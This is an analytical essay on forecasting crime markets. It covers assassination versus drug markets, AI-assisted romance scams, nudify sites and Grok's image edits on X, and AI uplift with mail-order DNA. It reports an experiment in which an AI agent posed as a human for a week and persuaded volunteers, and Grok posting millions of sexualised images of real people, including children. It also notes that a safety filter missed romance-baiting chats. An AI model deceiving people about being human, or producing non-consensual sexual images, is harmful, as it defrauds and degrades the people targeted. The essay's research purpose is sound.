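Suppose a dealer sells a $100 packet that costs $60 to supply, and good service would lead to ten more sales at a profit of $40 each. Taking the money without sending the packet would save the dealer $60 but lose $400 in later profit. A dealer who expects no more sales has no later profit to lose. For example, the seller of one of Silk Road's five most popular items cut the price by about 20% before a big sale in April 2012, then vanished, apparently leaving many paid orders unfilled.

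For a hired killer, n is close to zero from the start, because few clients want a second murder and a client who posted a good review would be confessing to the first. s is enormous because it includes the risk of life in prison. At almost any price, the killer does better to take the money and do nothing.

Escrow does not solve this if the site holding the money is fraudulent. Silk Road's operators could expect to earn more from years of commission than from stealing one month's deposits. A murder site with no completed jobs has no such income to protect. It also has difficulty getting started because customers cannot test it with a small purchase, as a new drug buyer can by risking $20 on a stranger.

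Bell's scheme avoids part of the problem by paying only after the death. Donors would not have to trust the killer, and newspapers would report whether an official had died. But the killer would have to trust the organisation holding the prize. Bell wanted the organisation to prove that it had paid previous winners, but the first killer would have to act without that proof.

Drug markets and assassination markets differ more in what happens after a sale than in the police attention they attract. A few grams in an envelope may attract no attention at all, and Silk Road's sellers offered to ship about half of the items worldwide, whereas a murder leaves a body, a crime scene and often a connection between victim and client. Emily Wilson, a researcher at the security firm Terbium Labs, told the New York Times that a site openly selling murder makes itself too big a target. But Silk Road was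 notorious too, and it kept growing throughout Christin's study even though a US senator publicly demanded action against it in 2011.

Police have also traced clients through their payments. Tech4Humanity Lab's *Debunking Online Hitmen* describes an Italian man who was arrested in 2021 after his cryptocurrency payment was traced. Bell could reply that his scheme required digital cash that is harder to trace than Bitcoin. Such cash might protect clients, but it would not supply a killer or hide one from witnesses.

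### What a forecaster could have known

In 2011, a forecaster using a checklist of technologies would have scored drug markets and assassination markets the same, since both had anonymous contact and a payment channel. The technology was not enough, so a forecaster also had to ask who would supply the service, why a stranger would trust them and what would happen after the first sale. Much of the answer was available in the 1990s, because researchers and police already knew that clients tended to hire killers through acquaintances.

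Silk Road's weapons trade supports the same conclusion. In March 2012 its operators moved weapons sales to a sister site, the Armory, which used similar technology. The Armory closed that August, reportedly for lack of business.

Two forecasts are too few to estimate a base rate, the share of such predictions that come true. They are also not a random sample. People remember May's forecast because drug markets appeared, and Bell's because his idea was so shocking. The record of outcomes may be incomplete too, since a killing paid for anonymously might look like any other unsolved murder.

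The explanation is also vulnerable to the hindsight it is meant to correct, because it is easy to find a missing part once a market has failed. If Silk Road had failed, analysts could have blamed Bitcoin's wild price swings or the risk of giving a drug dealer a postal address. A stricter test would be to list the parts a new market needs, and say which are missing, before anyone knows whether it will grow.

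## AI and the organised scam industry

Forecasters can draw up such a list for AI-assisted scams now, before the outcome is known. In one common scam, often called *romance baiting*, a stranger befriends or courts someone online, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, attributes most cryptocurrency investment scams to organised groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficking victims as forced labour.

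For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations, including 115 low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors. The workers send "wrong number" texts or approach people through dating profiles, and drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply. They spend weeks or months building the victim's trust while posing as someone attractive and successful, then hand the conversation to a senior specialist, who gets the victim to deposit money on a fake trading site. The site shows invented profits and often pays out a small withdrawal. When the victim tries to take out more, the specialist demands made-up taxes and fees until the victim runs out of money or gives up.

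| Part | Before generative AI | What AI does now |
|---|---|---|
| First contact | Mass texts, dating and social media profiles | Varies the opening message, mostly in trials |
| Conversation | Workers copying from scripts | Drafts, polishes and translates replies |
| Face and voice | Photographs, stand-ins on video calls | Swaps faces in short calls, clones voices |
| Fake trading site | Copies on sale for about $200 | Little reported change |
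| Payment channel | Cryptocurrency, bank transfers, couriers | Little reported change |
| Laundering | Specialist networks, money mules | Little reported change |
| Labour | Forced labour in compounds, smaller teams elsewhere | Lets each worker handle more victims |

The gangs had all these parts before language models became their main writing tool in 2024. They added AI to a business that already worked, as spammers did with botnets, so forecasters cannot measure a lag between the arrival of a last missing part and the harm. A forecast depends on whether AI has eased a bottleneck.

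### How scam centres use AI

Most of the labour in organised scams is conversation. In one scam division of about 300 people in Myanmar, Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the staff handled first contact and trust-building. The other 13% extracted the money, laundered it, ran the technology and managed everyone else.

From late 2024 the researchers also asked insiders about AI, and all 34 they interviewed reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and asked for a reply, or had the model translate their drafts into languages such as Arabic and Portuguese. Fewer than 35% described more ambitious trials, such as one worker using AI to chat with several victims at once. Nobody reported a model handling the whole trust-building stage alone. Insiders said the main barrier was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than automated access to developers'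 models.

Chatting with many victims at once has since gone beyond small trials. ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man trafficked to a scam centre in Myanmar. On a typical shift he posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman and chatted with more than 100 people, while supervisors patrolled with electric batons. Records he smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in a month. His software relied on American AI models, which greatly increased how much he could do but did not replace him. Similar tools, built chiefly with ChatGPT and Gemini, let scammers work in dozens of languages and monitor their workers.

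### False faces and cloned voices

Interviewees said that short video calls with a swapped face were already routine. Scammers use them to reassure victims who have begun to wonder whether the person in the photographs is real.

Gangs still pay people to appear on camera. *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026) describes a Telegram advertisement from late October 2026 that offered a model $4,000 to $5,000 a month to work nights in Pakistan. Moses Ngeth, a security analyst who has reviewed thousands of scam job advertisements, says such offers typically recruit people for romance-scam video calls. The pay suggests that convincing performers are scarce. Face-swapping software also needs someone in front of the camera, so the advertisement does not show that the software has failed.

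A deepfake can also impersonate a particular person. *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026) describes a case in which a fake version of Singapore's prime minister joined a Zoom call, thanked a man for his time, and helped fraudsters take US$3.8 million from him. The deepfake gave the fraudsters' request authority, but it could not provide the other thing they needed, somewhere to receive the money.

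Fraudsters use cloned voices in "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these scams in 2025, according to the FBI. Businesses reported losing $3.05 billion to email and payment impersonation, including about $30 million (1%) to impersonation involving AI. The other 99% may include losses to deepfakes that nobody noticed.

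### Comparing AI with human operators

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a language model could build trust better than a person. Twenty-two volunteers, mostly from a university community, chatted on WhatsApp for a week with two partners they believed were human. One of the partners was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The agent split up long messages, added typing mistakes, waited before replying and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, as a stand-in for a fake investment platform.

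The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (four people). Volunteers also rated the AI as more trustworthy and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One volunteer called its company "almost addictive".

The experiment supports a narrower claim than the one in *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), which cites the result as direct evidence that AI already outperforms human operators. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and Gressel and colleagues expect real scammers to do better. The AI recommended a productivity app and the people recommended a puzzle game, so the choice of apps may explain some of the gap. Installing a free app is also much less risky than sending someone your savings. Still, the AI kept up a false identity for a week, and developers have since released much stronger models.

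### Scam reports before and after ChatGPT

Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, looked for AI's effect in reports of real crimes. They used an interrupted time series, which fits a straight line to the counts before an event and checks whether the line jumps or changes slope afterwards:

reports in week t = b₀ + b₁ × t + b₂ × after + b₃ × weeks since the event

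Here b₀ is the starting level and b₁ is the trend before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. The term "after" is 0 before the release and 1 from then on, so b₂ measures the jump and b₃ measures the change in slope.

| | Malicious internet addresses (AbuseIPDB) | Cryptocurrency scams (Chainabuse) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of data | January 2022 | January 2021 |
| End of data | October 2023 | October 2023 |
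| Reports collected | 464 million | 281,115 |
| Existing weekly trend (b₁) | +14,110 | +4.2 |
| Jump in weekly reports (b₂) | +1.12 million | +722 |
| Change in weekly trend (b₃) | −16,670, not significant | +10.2 |

Malicious addresses jumped to about 24% above the level the earlier trend predicted, and cryptocurrency scams to about 76% above it. Luu and Samuel conclude that the release of generative AI is associated with more cybercrime.

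The timing makes it doubtful that AI caused the jumps. They appear at ChatGPT's release, before criminals had much time to adopt it, and a scam that takes weeks to develop cannot produce a victim's complaint immediately. b₂ would also include the effect of anything else that changed in late 2022. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November, and more people may have learned about the reporting sites. Luu and Samuel found that the result for cryptocurrency scams held after they adjusted for Bitcoin's price, but their main models have no comparison series, such as reports of a crime that ChatGPT could not assist. The scam model's weekly estimates also add up to only about 164,000 reports, compared with the 281,115 collected, so even the size of the jump is uncertain.

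Complaints to the FBI about phishing and related impersonation fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, while complaints about investment fraud rose from 39,570 to 72,984. The delayed rise in phishing that Lukošiūtė and Swanda could not rule out has not appeared in these figures.

### What victims have lost

| What the figure covers | Year | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| All internet crime reported to the FBI | 2025 | $20.9 billion |
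| Investment fraud reported to the FBI | 2025 | $8.65 billion |
| Investment fraud involving cryptocurrency (included above) | 2025 | $7.2 billion |
| Romance and confidence fraud reported to the FBI | 2025 | $929 million |
| Cryptocurrency scams worldwide, Chainalysis's first count | 2025 | $14 billion |
| All fraud against Americans, US Federal Trade Commission estimate | 2024 | Nearly $200 billion |

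The Federal Trade Commission's figure, which ABC News reports, is much larger because it allows for unreported fraud. Marketplace's *Inside a Cambodian cyber scam compound* (2026) gives an estimate of $10 billion a year for American losses to Southeast Asian scam operations alone. In Britain, romance fraud costs £106 million a year, according to figures Mai and colleagues cite.

ForkLog, the source for Chainalysis's count, adds that the total could exceed $17 billion as more data arrives. *Mass texts and EZ-Pass phishing* (Garcia, 2026) uses the higher figure. Chainalysis later raised its first count of scam losses for 2024 from $9.9 billion to $12 billion, as it did with its ransomware figures. The fairest comparison between years is therefore between first counts, which rose by 41%.

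Rising losses alone are poor evidence that AI is responsible, because losses were growing quickly before ChatGPT. Total losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, an increase of about 145% in two years. They then took three years to double. The pandemic may explain some of the earlier growth, so the slowdown does not show that AI had no effect.

### Why "AI-related" losses do not measure AI's effect

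The FBI did not count AI-related complaints separately in 2023 or 2024. For 2025 it counted 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of all reported losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses.

These figures depend on what victims noticed. The FBI says many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved, which would make the total too low. Some complaints may also mention AI for other reasons, such as a scammer selling a fake AI trading program.

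Even perfect labels would show only whether a scammer had used AI, not whether the scam would have failed without it. If AI raised the share of targets who fall for a scam from 4% to 5%, four in every five victims would have lost their money anyway. AI would then be responsible for a fifth of the $632 million, or about $126 million. But if scammers used AI in every investment scam and most victims failed to notice, AI's share would be a fifth of $8.65 billion, or about $1.7 billion. The labelled total could therefore be several times too high or too low.

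Chainalysis found that scam operations whose cryptocurrency payments linked them to sellers of AI tools took $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for other operations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*. Larger gangs can afford more tools of every kind, so AI may not have caused the difference. Those other operations probably also include many AI users, because a worker with an ordinary ChatGPT account would leave no such link.

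### Labour or money as the bottleneck

On one reading, AI removes the need for a large workforce. If a model can do the work of the 87% of workers who chat with victims, a small team could run a large scam from anywhere, with no compound for police to raid. AI also lets gangs target people in languages for which they once had to find speakers. Koorimannil's targets included a tailor in Kurdistan and a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan.

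Small teams already run scams without AI or compounds. *A World of Deceit* (Amerhauser and Goodwin, 2026) describes scam centres in flats, villas and even prisons. AI could make these teams as productive as a compound.

Collecting and laundering the money may still limit the industry. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that gangs let only their most skilled people handle the final step of taking a victim's money, because a mistake can waste weeks of work. Scammers also need people to pick up some payments. In about 725 complaints to the FBI in 2025, scammers had sent couriers to collect cash or gold, and victims lost $311.8 million, or roughly $430,000 each on average.

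How much AI increases a scam gang's takings depends on how many victims each stage of the scam can handle. In an invented example, a gang's chat workers prepare 250 victims a month, and its specialists and launderers can handle 300. If AI doubles the chat workers' output to 500, the gang can still defraud only 300 people, an increase of 20%. It might instead keep output at 250 and dismiss half its chat workers, which would cut its costs without taking more from victims. If the specialists and launderers could handle 1,000, the same AI would double the gang's takings.

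The evidence on laundering is mixed. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026), Chainalysis found that Chinese-language laundering networks grew from a handful of active cryptocurrency wallets a few years ago to nearly 1,800 in 2025. This growth suggests that laundering services are becoming easier to buy, which makes laundering less likely to be the bottleneck. Chainalysis estimates that the networks processed $16.1 billion in 2025, but another analysis company, TRM, puts the figure above $100 billion, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *National Security Advisory Open Source Reporting on Risks Posed by Digital Assets*.

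The loss figures don't settle whether scams are reaching more people. Investment fraud complaints to the FBI rose 52% in 2025, while the average loss fell from about $137,000 to $118,500, as one would expect if cheaper conversations let scammers pursue more victims. Chainalysis reports the opposite pattern, with the average loss rising from $782 to $2,764. Total losses in its data rose by a much smaller proportion, which implies fewer, larger payments.

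Scam gangs still want workers. ABC News reports that satellite images show at least 25 new compounds built in Myanmar since a crackdown in autumn 2025. Gangs would have little reason to build them if AI had made a large workforce unnecessary. For now, AI seems to make scam workers more productive, but it is unclear how much this has increased the total stolen.

Better evidence would come from following the same gangs over time and watching the prices of the services they buy.

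| Observation | If AI has removed the main bottleneck | If collection and laundering remain the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| A gang adopts AI but keeps its payment methods | Takings rise sharply | Takings change little and staff numbers fall |
| AI translation opens a new language | Total victims rise | Victims shift between languages |
| AI use spreads across the industry | Laundering fees stay steady | Laundering fees rise |
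| A large laundering service closes | Losses barely change | Losses fall until gangs find a replacement |

Leaked accounts from scam centres could provide the first kind of evidence. The language comparison would need to use places with similar access to banks and cryptocurrency, because scammers gain little from a new language if its speakers cannot easily send money.

### Measures that do not depend on detecting AI

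AI-run romance-baiting scams are hard to detect because most of the conversation is ordinary friendly chat. Gressel and colleagues tested Meta's safety filter, Llama Guard 3, on simulated conversations. It caught 97.6% of tax scams but correctly flagged none of the 250 romance-baiting conversations. Measures against scammers' accounts, internet access, compounds and payments can work whether a person or an AI writes the messages.

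Social media platforms can make false profiles harder to open. Insiders said that a profile backed by an identity document cost $70 to $100, so removing profiles quickly would raise a gang's costs by an unknown amount.

Crackdowns on scam compounds and their internet access have mostly moved the industry from place to place. After the 2025 crackdown in Myanmar, scammers in at least 13 of the new compounds used the satellite internet service Starlink between March and May 2026. Cambodia began a year-long crackdown in July 2025, and in August 2026 its government declared that no compounds remained. Le reports that operators are moving to other countries and rebuilding on a smaller scale. The United States has issued 146 sanctions to press Cambodia to act, according to Marketplace.

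Banks can freeze stolen money if scammers have not yet moved it out of the receiving account. In 2025 an FBI team asked banks to freeze payments in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, and the banks froze $679 million, or 58%. The frozen money equals only about 3% of all losses reported that year. The method works best for bank transfers that victims report quickly. Only 64 of the 642 cases involving people aged 60 or over were investment scams, in which victims usually pay in cryptocurrency.

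Instant payments leave less time to act because money arrives within seconds and the recipient can send it on before the victim suspects anything. Splitting the money adds to the problem, and in some thefts from hijacked bank accounts the FBI found 50 or more simultaneous transfers to accounts at several banks.

A freeze can protect later victims too. In March 2025 the FBI had a bank freeze an account that had received a $1.3 million payment for a house. The next month a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The bank alerted the city's bank, which recalled the money.

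The FBI also looks for people who are still paying scammers and warns them. Its Operation Level Up notified 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, 78% of whom had not known they were being scammed. The bureau estimates this saved them $225.9 million, or about $60,000 each, though nobody can know how much more they would have sent.

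## AI image editing and social networks

To make a fake sexual image of someone, a person needs a photograph of the target and a tool that can alter it. If they want to humiliate the target, they also need an audience. Many people who make these images don't want the target's money, so unlike scammers, they don't need a way to collect it.

### From face swaps to nudify services

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with actresses' faces swapped in. Members of a forum with the same name shared free software for making more. The software needed many pictures of the target and some technical skill. Reddit banned the forum in February 2018, and a replacement called MrDeepfakes launched a week later, according to *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026).

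DeepNude, a desktop program released in June 2019, could produce a fake nude from one photograph of a clothed woman. The full version cost $50. The developer withdrew the program within days of the first press coverage, but copies kept circulating.

Businesses then began offering the same thing through websites, apps and chat bots, which are now called *nudify services*. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) counts more than 200 of them. They are built on freely available models and let people with no technical skill make an image within minutes.

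| Period | Change in the model | Change in access |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | Swaps a face into a video, given many pictures | Free software and advice on a forum |
| 2019 | Undresses a woman from one photograph | A $50 program that needs no skill |
| 2020–25 | More realistic pictures, then video | Websites and bots with advertising and easy payment |
| December 2025 | Edits photographs on written instruction, as other models already could | A free command in replies on X, which posts the result publicly |

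### Who supplies the nudify sites

Nudify services depend on ordinary internet companies. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, audited 85 of the sites. Amazon or Cloudflare appeared to provide hosting or content delivery for 62 of them. Customers could sign in with a Google account on 53. Some sites took card payments through companies such as PayPal and Coinbase, directly or through an intermediary.

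These sellers are harder to cut off from payment than spam-advertised pharmacies were. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked card and payment companies to stop serving them, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). But many sites that display familiar payment logos route the money through cryptocurrency intermediaries, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026). Others accept Telegram Stars, a virtual currency that customers can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores.

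Indicator found that Meta ran more than 25,000 advertisements for nudify tools in 2025, although the company had promised a crackdown that June. Some of the advertised services appeared to be scams that never delivered a picture. Users also promote the tools. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) examines six Reddit forums in which 1,543 of 17,386 users mentioned a commercial nudify app. Those users often posted referral links too.

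Display advertising accounted for 2.7% of visits to the ten most popular sites in ISD's study, search engines for 25%, and direct visits for 52.4%. Some people who visited directly may have first found the site through an advertisement, so the 2.7% probably understates advertising's contribution.

| Source | What it counted | Period | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphika, reported by Fortune (2023) | Undressing websites | September 2023 | 24 million visitors |
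| Indicator | Ten leading sites | October 2025 | Over 10 million visits |
| ISD | 181 sites | December 2025 to March 2026 | Over 40 million visitors a month |

The 24 million and 40 million figures cover different lists of sites, so the difference between them doesn't measure audience growth. ISD also included face-swap and general image-editing sites that lacked safeguards, so some of the 40 million probably came for harmless edits, and anyone who used several sites may be counted more than once. However, ISD looked only for sites that ordinary search engines could find, so it may have missed others. Indicator's count is the best guide to growth, and it rose just 4% in six months.

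Income is harder to estimate. Indicator puts it in the millions, and ISD found images on sale for as little as $1, often after a few free ones. If 1% of 40 million monthly visitors spent $5 each, the sites would take in $24 million a year, but only $2.4 million if 0.1% did. Narrowing this range requires evidence about how many visitors pay, which traffic counts don't provide.

### Grok's editing command on X

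Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. In late December 2025, Grok became able to edit photos posted on X. A user could reply to a stranger's picture and tell Grok to put the person in a bikini, and Grok would post the result in the same conversation.

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that making and spreading such an image used to take four steps: finding a tool, uploading a photograph, generating the image in private and publishing it elsewhere. Grok combined all four into a single reply.

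Use of the command surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Several groups then estimated how many were sexual, including the New York Times, where Conger and colleagues work, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. The French non-profit AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), and the independent researcher Genevieve Oh counted a single day's output.

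| Researchers | Sample | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 images, 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or 3 million |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 images | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Oh | 24 hours of Grok's posts | Suggestive or undressing images | 85%, or 6,700 an hour |

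All four found that a large share of the images were sexual. Their percentages differ mainly because they defined "sexual" differently. CCDH counted images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, and it did not check the original photographs, the users' requests or whether the person had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of its 3 million images could therefore show people who had asked Grok to edit their own pictures.

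The totals are also uncertain. If 6,700 images an hour made up 85% of Grok's output, Grok posted about 190,000 images on the day Oh studied. Conger and colleagues used an analytics company's count, which averages about 490,000 a day. Oh may have measured a quieter day or missed some posts.

CCDH's estimate for children is the least precise. It found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000. With so few cases, chance alone could move the estimate by about 20% in either direction, and judging someone's age from an altered picture adds error. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but CCDH's figure is a central estimate, not a minimum. CCDH's category also included children in revealing clothing, which may not always meet the legal definition.

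AI models did most of the sorting in these studies, and they can overcount. In the study by Fontana and colleagues, a person checked 2,643 conversations that a model had flagged and found that in only 1,526 (58%) had a user asked for a sexual image of a real person and Grok made it. The January counts used different models and looser definitions, so that error rate doesn't carry over to them, but it is a reason not to treat them as exact.

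### Did distribution matter more than capability?

Oh's research also provided evidence that distribution mattered. Grok was posting 6,700 sexual images an hour, while five other leading websites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79 an hour (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*).

This comparison covers only publicly visible images, whereas nudify services normally return the picture privately to the customer. If one in ten of the 40 million monthly visitors in ISD's study made a single picture, that would be 4 million pictures a month, more than CCDH's estimate for Grok. X clearly made sexual deepfakes far more public, but it is unknown whether it also greatly increased their number.

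A better test uses a time when access changed but the model did not. On 8 January, X limited image requests in Grok's replies to paying subscribers. Paul Bouchaud, lead researcher at AI Forensics, saw "the same kind of outcome, just fewer than before", according to WIRED's *X Didn’t Fix Grok's ‘Undressing’ Problem*. Oh's count then fell 78%, to about 1,500 an hour, though this figure is second-hand, from The Gentle Light's *X restricts Grok image generation to paid users after backlash*.

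The paywall may not have caused the whole fall. Requests had already peaked on 2 January, at 199,612, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*, so interest was probably fading. Some users may also have moved to Grok's separate app, where nobody could count their images.

The New Year surge is a weaker test. CCDH dates the editing feature's launch to 29 December, so the feature was available for only the last two of the nine days before Musk's post. The fourteenfold rise therefore reflects the combined effects of a new function, easy access and publicity from the network's owner.

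Earlier versions of Grok help to separate these. Its first image generator, in August 2024, had few safeguards but was available only to paying subscribers. They used it to make many pictures of politicians and celebrities, as The Guardian's *Grok doesn’t reject prompts depicting violent and explicit content* describes. In summer 2025 xAI added a "spicy mode" for adult content. An xAI model that would make sexual images was therefore available for months before anyone measured abuse on January's scale.

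Improved capability probably mattered too. A command in a reply is useful only if the model can follow a short instruction, alter a single photograph convincingly and finish within seconds, which the face-swap software of 2017 could not do. The model also has to be cheap enough to run that a company can offer it free. X initially charged nothing, but at $1 each, the 1.8 million images that Conger and colleagues estimated would have cost users $1.8 million. Some of the apparent effect of wider access therefore depended on models becoming cheaper and better.

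The two explanations fit different periods. Access seems to have had a large effect on how many images appeared in public over a few weeks in January, when the model was roughly unchanged. That kind of access became possible because models improved over the eight years since the first face-swap forum. A forecaster who tracked only image quality would have noticed little new in December 2025.

### What early warnings expected

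Much of the early alarm about deepfakes concerned politics. A 2018 report on malicious uses of AI listed realistic fake video as a political threat. In June 2019, the US House intelligence committee held a hearing on deepfakes and national security. DeepNude, an app that made fake nude images of women from ordinary photos, appeared about two weeks later.

Some people did identify sexual abuse as a main harm. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron warned in 2018 about fake sex videos and about faked evidence that could swing an election. In 2019, the company Deeptrace found that 96% of the deepfake videos it located online were pornography made without consent. Its count could have missed political fakes that nobody detected, but pornography was clearly the main use at the time.

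Counting videos on pornography sites was a poorer way to predict who the later victims would be, because those sites mostly featured celebrities. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro examined 1,000 threads from a 4chan board for adult requests in 2024 and 2025. About 86% were requests for fake sexual images, and most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

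The closest warning about Grok came in August 2025, when the AI watchdog group the Midas Project and other organisations said that xAI's image generator could easily become a tool for undressing people. By then one company owned both the model and the social network, so the groups were warning about technologies that were already in place.

### What the responses achieved

X's paywall applied to requests in replies, but Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the separate Grok app remained free. On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked all users from using Grok's account to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The next day, Washington Times staff found that free users could still alter pictures through an edit button on X, according to Matthews (2026).

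Fontana and colleagues provide the best evidence of what happened later. They collected public Grok conversations from 19 February to 27 March and found that about 3% of the 50,041 image conversations they could analyse produced a sexual image of a real person at a user's request. This result does not establish a fall from 65% to 3%, because they used a much narrower definition and have no figures from before the restrictions.

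The confirmed cases came from 839 users, and nine of those users accounted for 20% of the cases. Suspending the most active accounts might therefore have removed a fair share of the remaining public abuse, at least until those users opened new accounts.

X was slow to remove images it had already published. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Fontana and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers reported intimate images to X. X removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity within three weeks, but it quickly removed similar images reported for copyright infringement.

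Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and Britain, the EU and California opened investigations. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, or ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers withdraw. Nine months after opening its investigation, Ofcom had narrowed it to illegal content and had reached no finding, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). An EU ban on nudify tools came into force at the start of December 2026, too recently for anyone to have measured its effect.

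Before the Grok episode, the United States enacted the Take It Down Act, which made it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. The House passed the act on 28 April 2025, and the site MrDeepfakes closed a week later after losing a service provider. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied whether these two events reduced deepfake activity on three other sites. For each site, they estimated what would have happened without the law or the closure, using a weighted average of other pornographic sections that had matched the deepfake section's earlier trend.

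Activity instead rose above expected levels, by 737 posts a week in the deepfake section of one site, 103 in the AI section of another, and about 3,300 on the 4chan board. The 4chan result is weaker because only nine boards were available for comparison and the site had been offline for much of late April. In the deepfake section, the increase began before the House vote.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure moved activity between sites. But improvements in image models would also raise posting in AI sections and leave other kinds of pornography unchanged, so researchers using this method could mistake their effect for the law's. The results are stronger evidence that the law and the closure failed to suppress deepfakes than that they caused the increase. The study ends in September 2025, eight months before the law required platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours.

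App stores have produced a more visible change. In March 2026, ISD easily found nudify apps in both Apple's and Google's stores, but by June the same searches no longer returned them. ISD did not measure whether those apps' users stopped using such tools or switched to nudify websites, which anyone with a browser can still reach.

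## AI and mail-order DNA

An AI model can give someone seeking a biological weapon at most advice or a design, whereas a nudify website can deliver a finished image. Turning the advice or design into something dangerous takes genetic material, equipment, supplies and laboratory skill, so AI becomes a biological risk only in combination with them.

Laboratories can order much of their genetic material by mail from companies that make DNA to specification. They use it to develop vaccines, medicines and crops. Some laboratories also have benchtop machines to make DNA themselves. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces concern about misuse to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. By the mid-2000s, private developers had written software that suppliers could use voluntarily to check their orders.

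*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes the two checks in *DNA-order screening*. The supplier compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins and reviews any close match. It also checks who the customer is, whether their institution is legitimate and whether their stated purpose is plausible.

| Part | Where it comes from | What AI has changed, on current evidence |
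|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and advice | Publications, teachers, AI models | Novices score much higher on computer-based tests |
| Protein design | Specialist AI software | Redesigned proteins could get past older screening software |
| Synthetic DNA | Commercial suppliers, benchtop machines | Suppliers have had to update their screening |
| Laboratory skill | Training and practice | No significant gain in the largest trial, in mid-2025 |
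| Equipment and other materials | Laboratories and their suppliers | Not tested in that trial |

Nobody is known to have caused an epidemic with ordered DNA, so forecasters can't measure a lag between the technology becoming available and the harm. They have to judge the combination of AI and mail-order DNA from experiments on its separate parts.

### Testing AI advice at the laboratory bench

AI helps beginners a lot with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold. The one exception was a set of virology questions requiring long written answers, on which novices did about equally well with and without AI.

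In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such gains carry over to physical work. They had 153 people with little or no laboratory experience work in a laboratory for eight weeks. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet. The rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions switched off.

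The participants attempted five tasks that together model building a virus, using a virus that does not cause disease. They worked alone, with safety training but no technical instruction, and could retry a task as often as they liked. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
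| Participants | 76 | 77 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. But AI users got further through the work, with more of them reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62.

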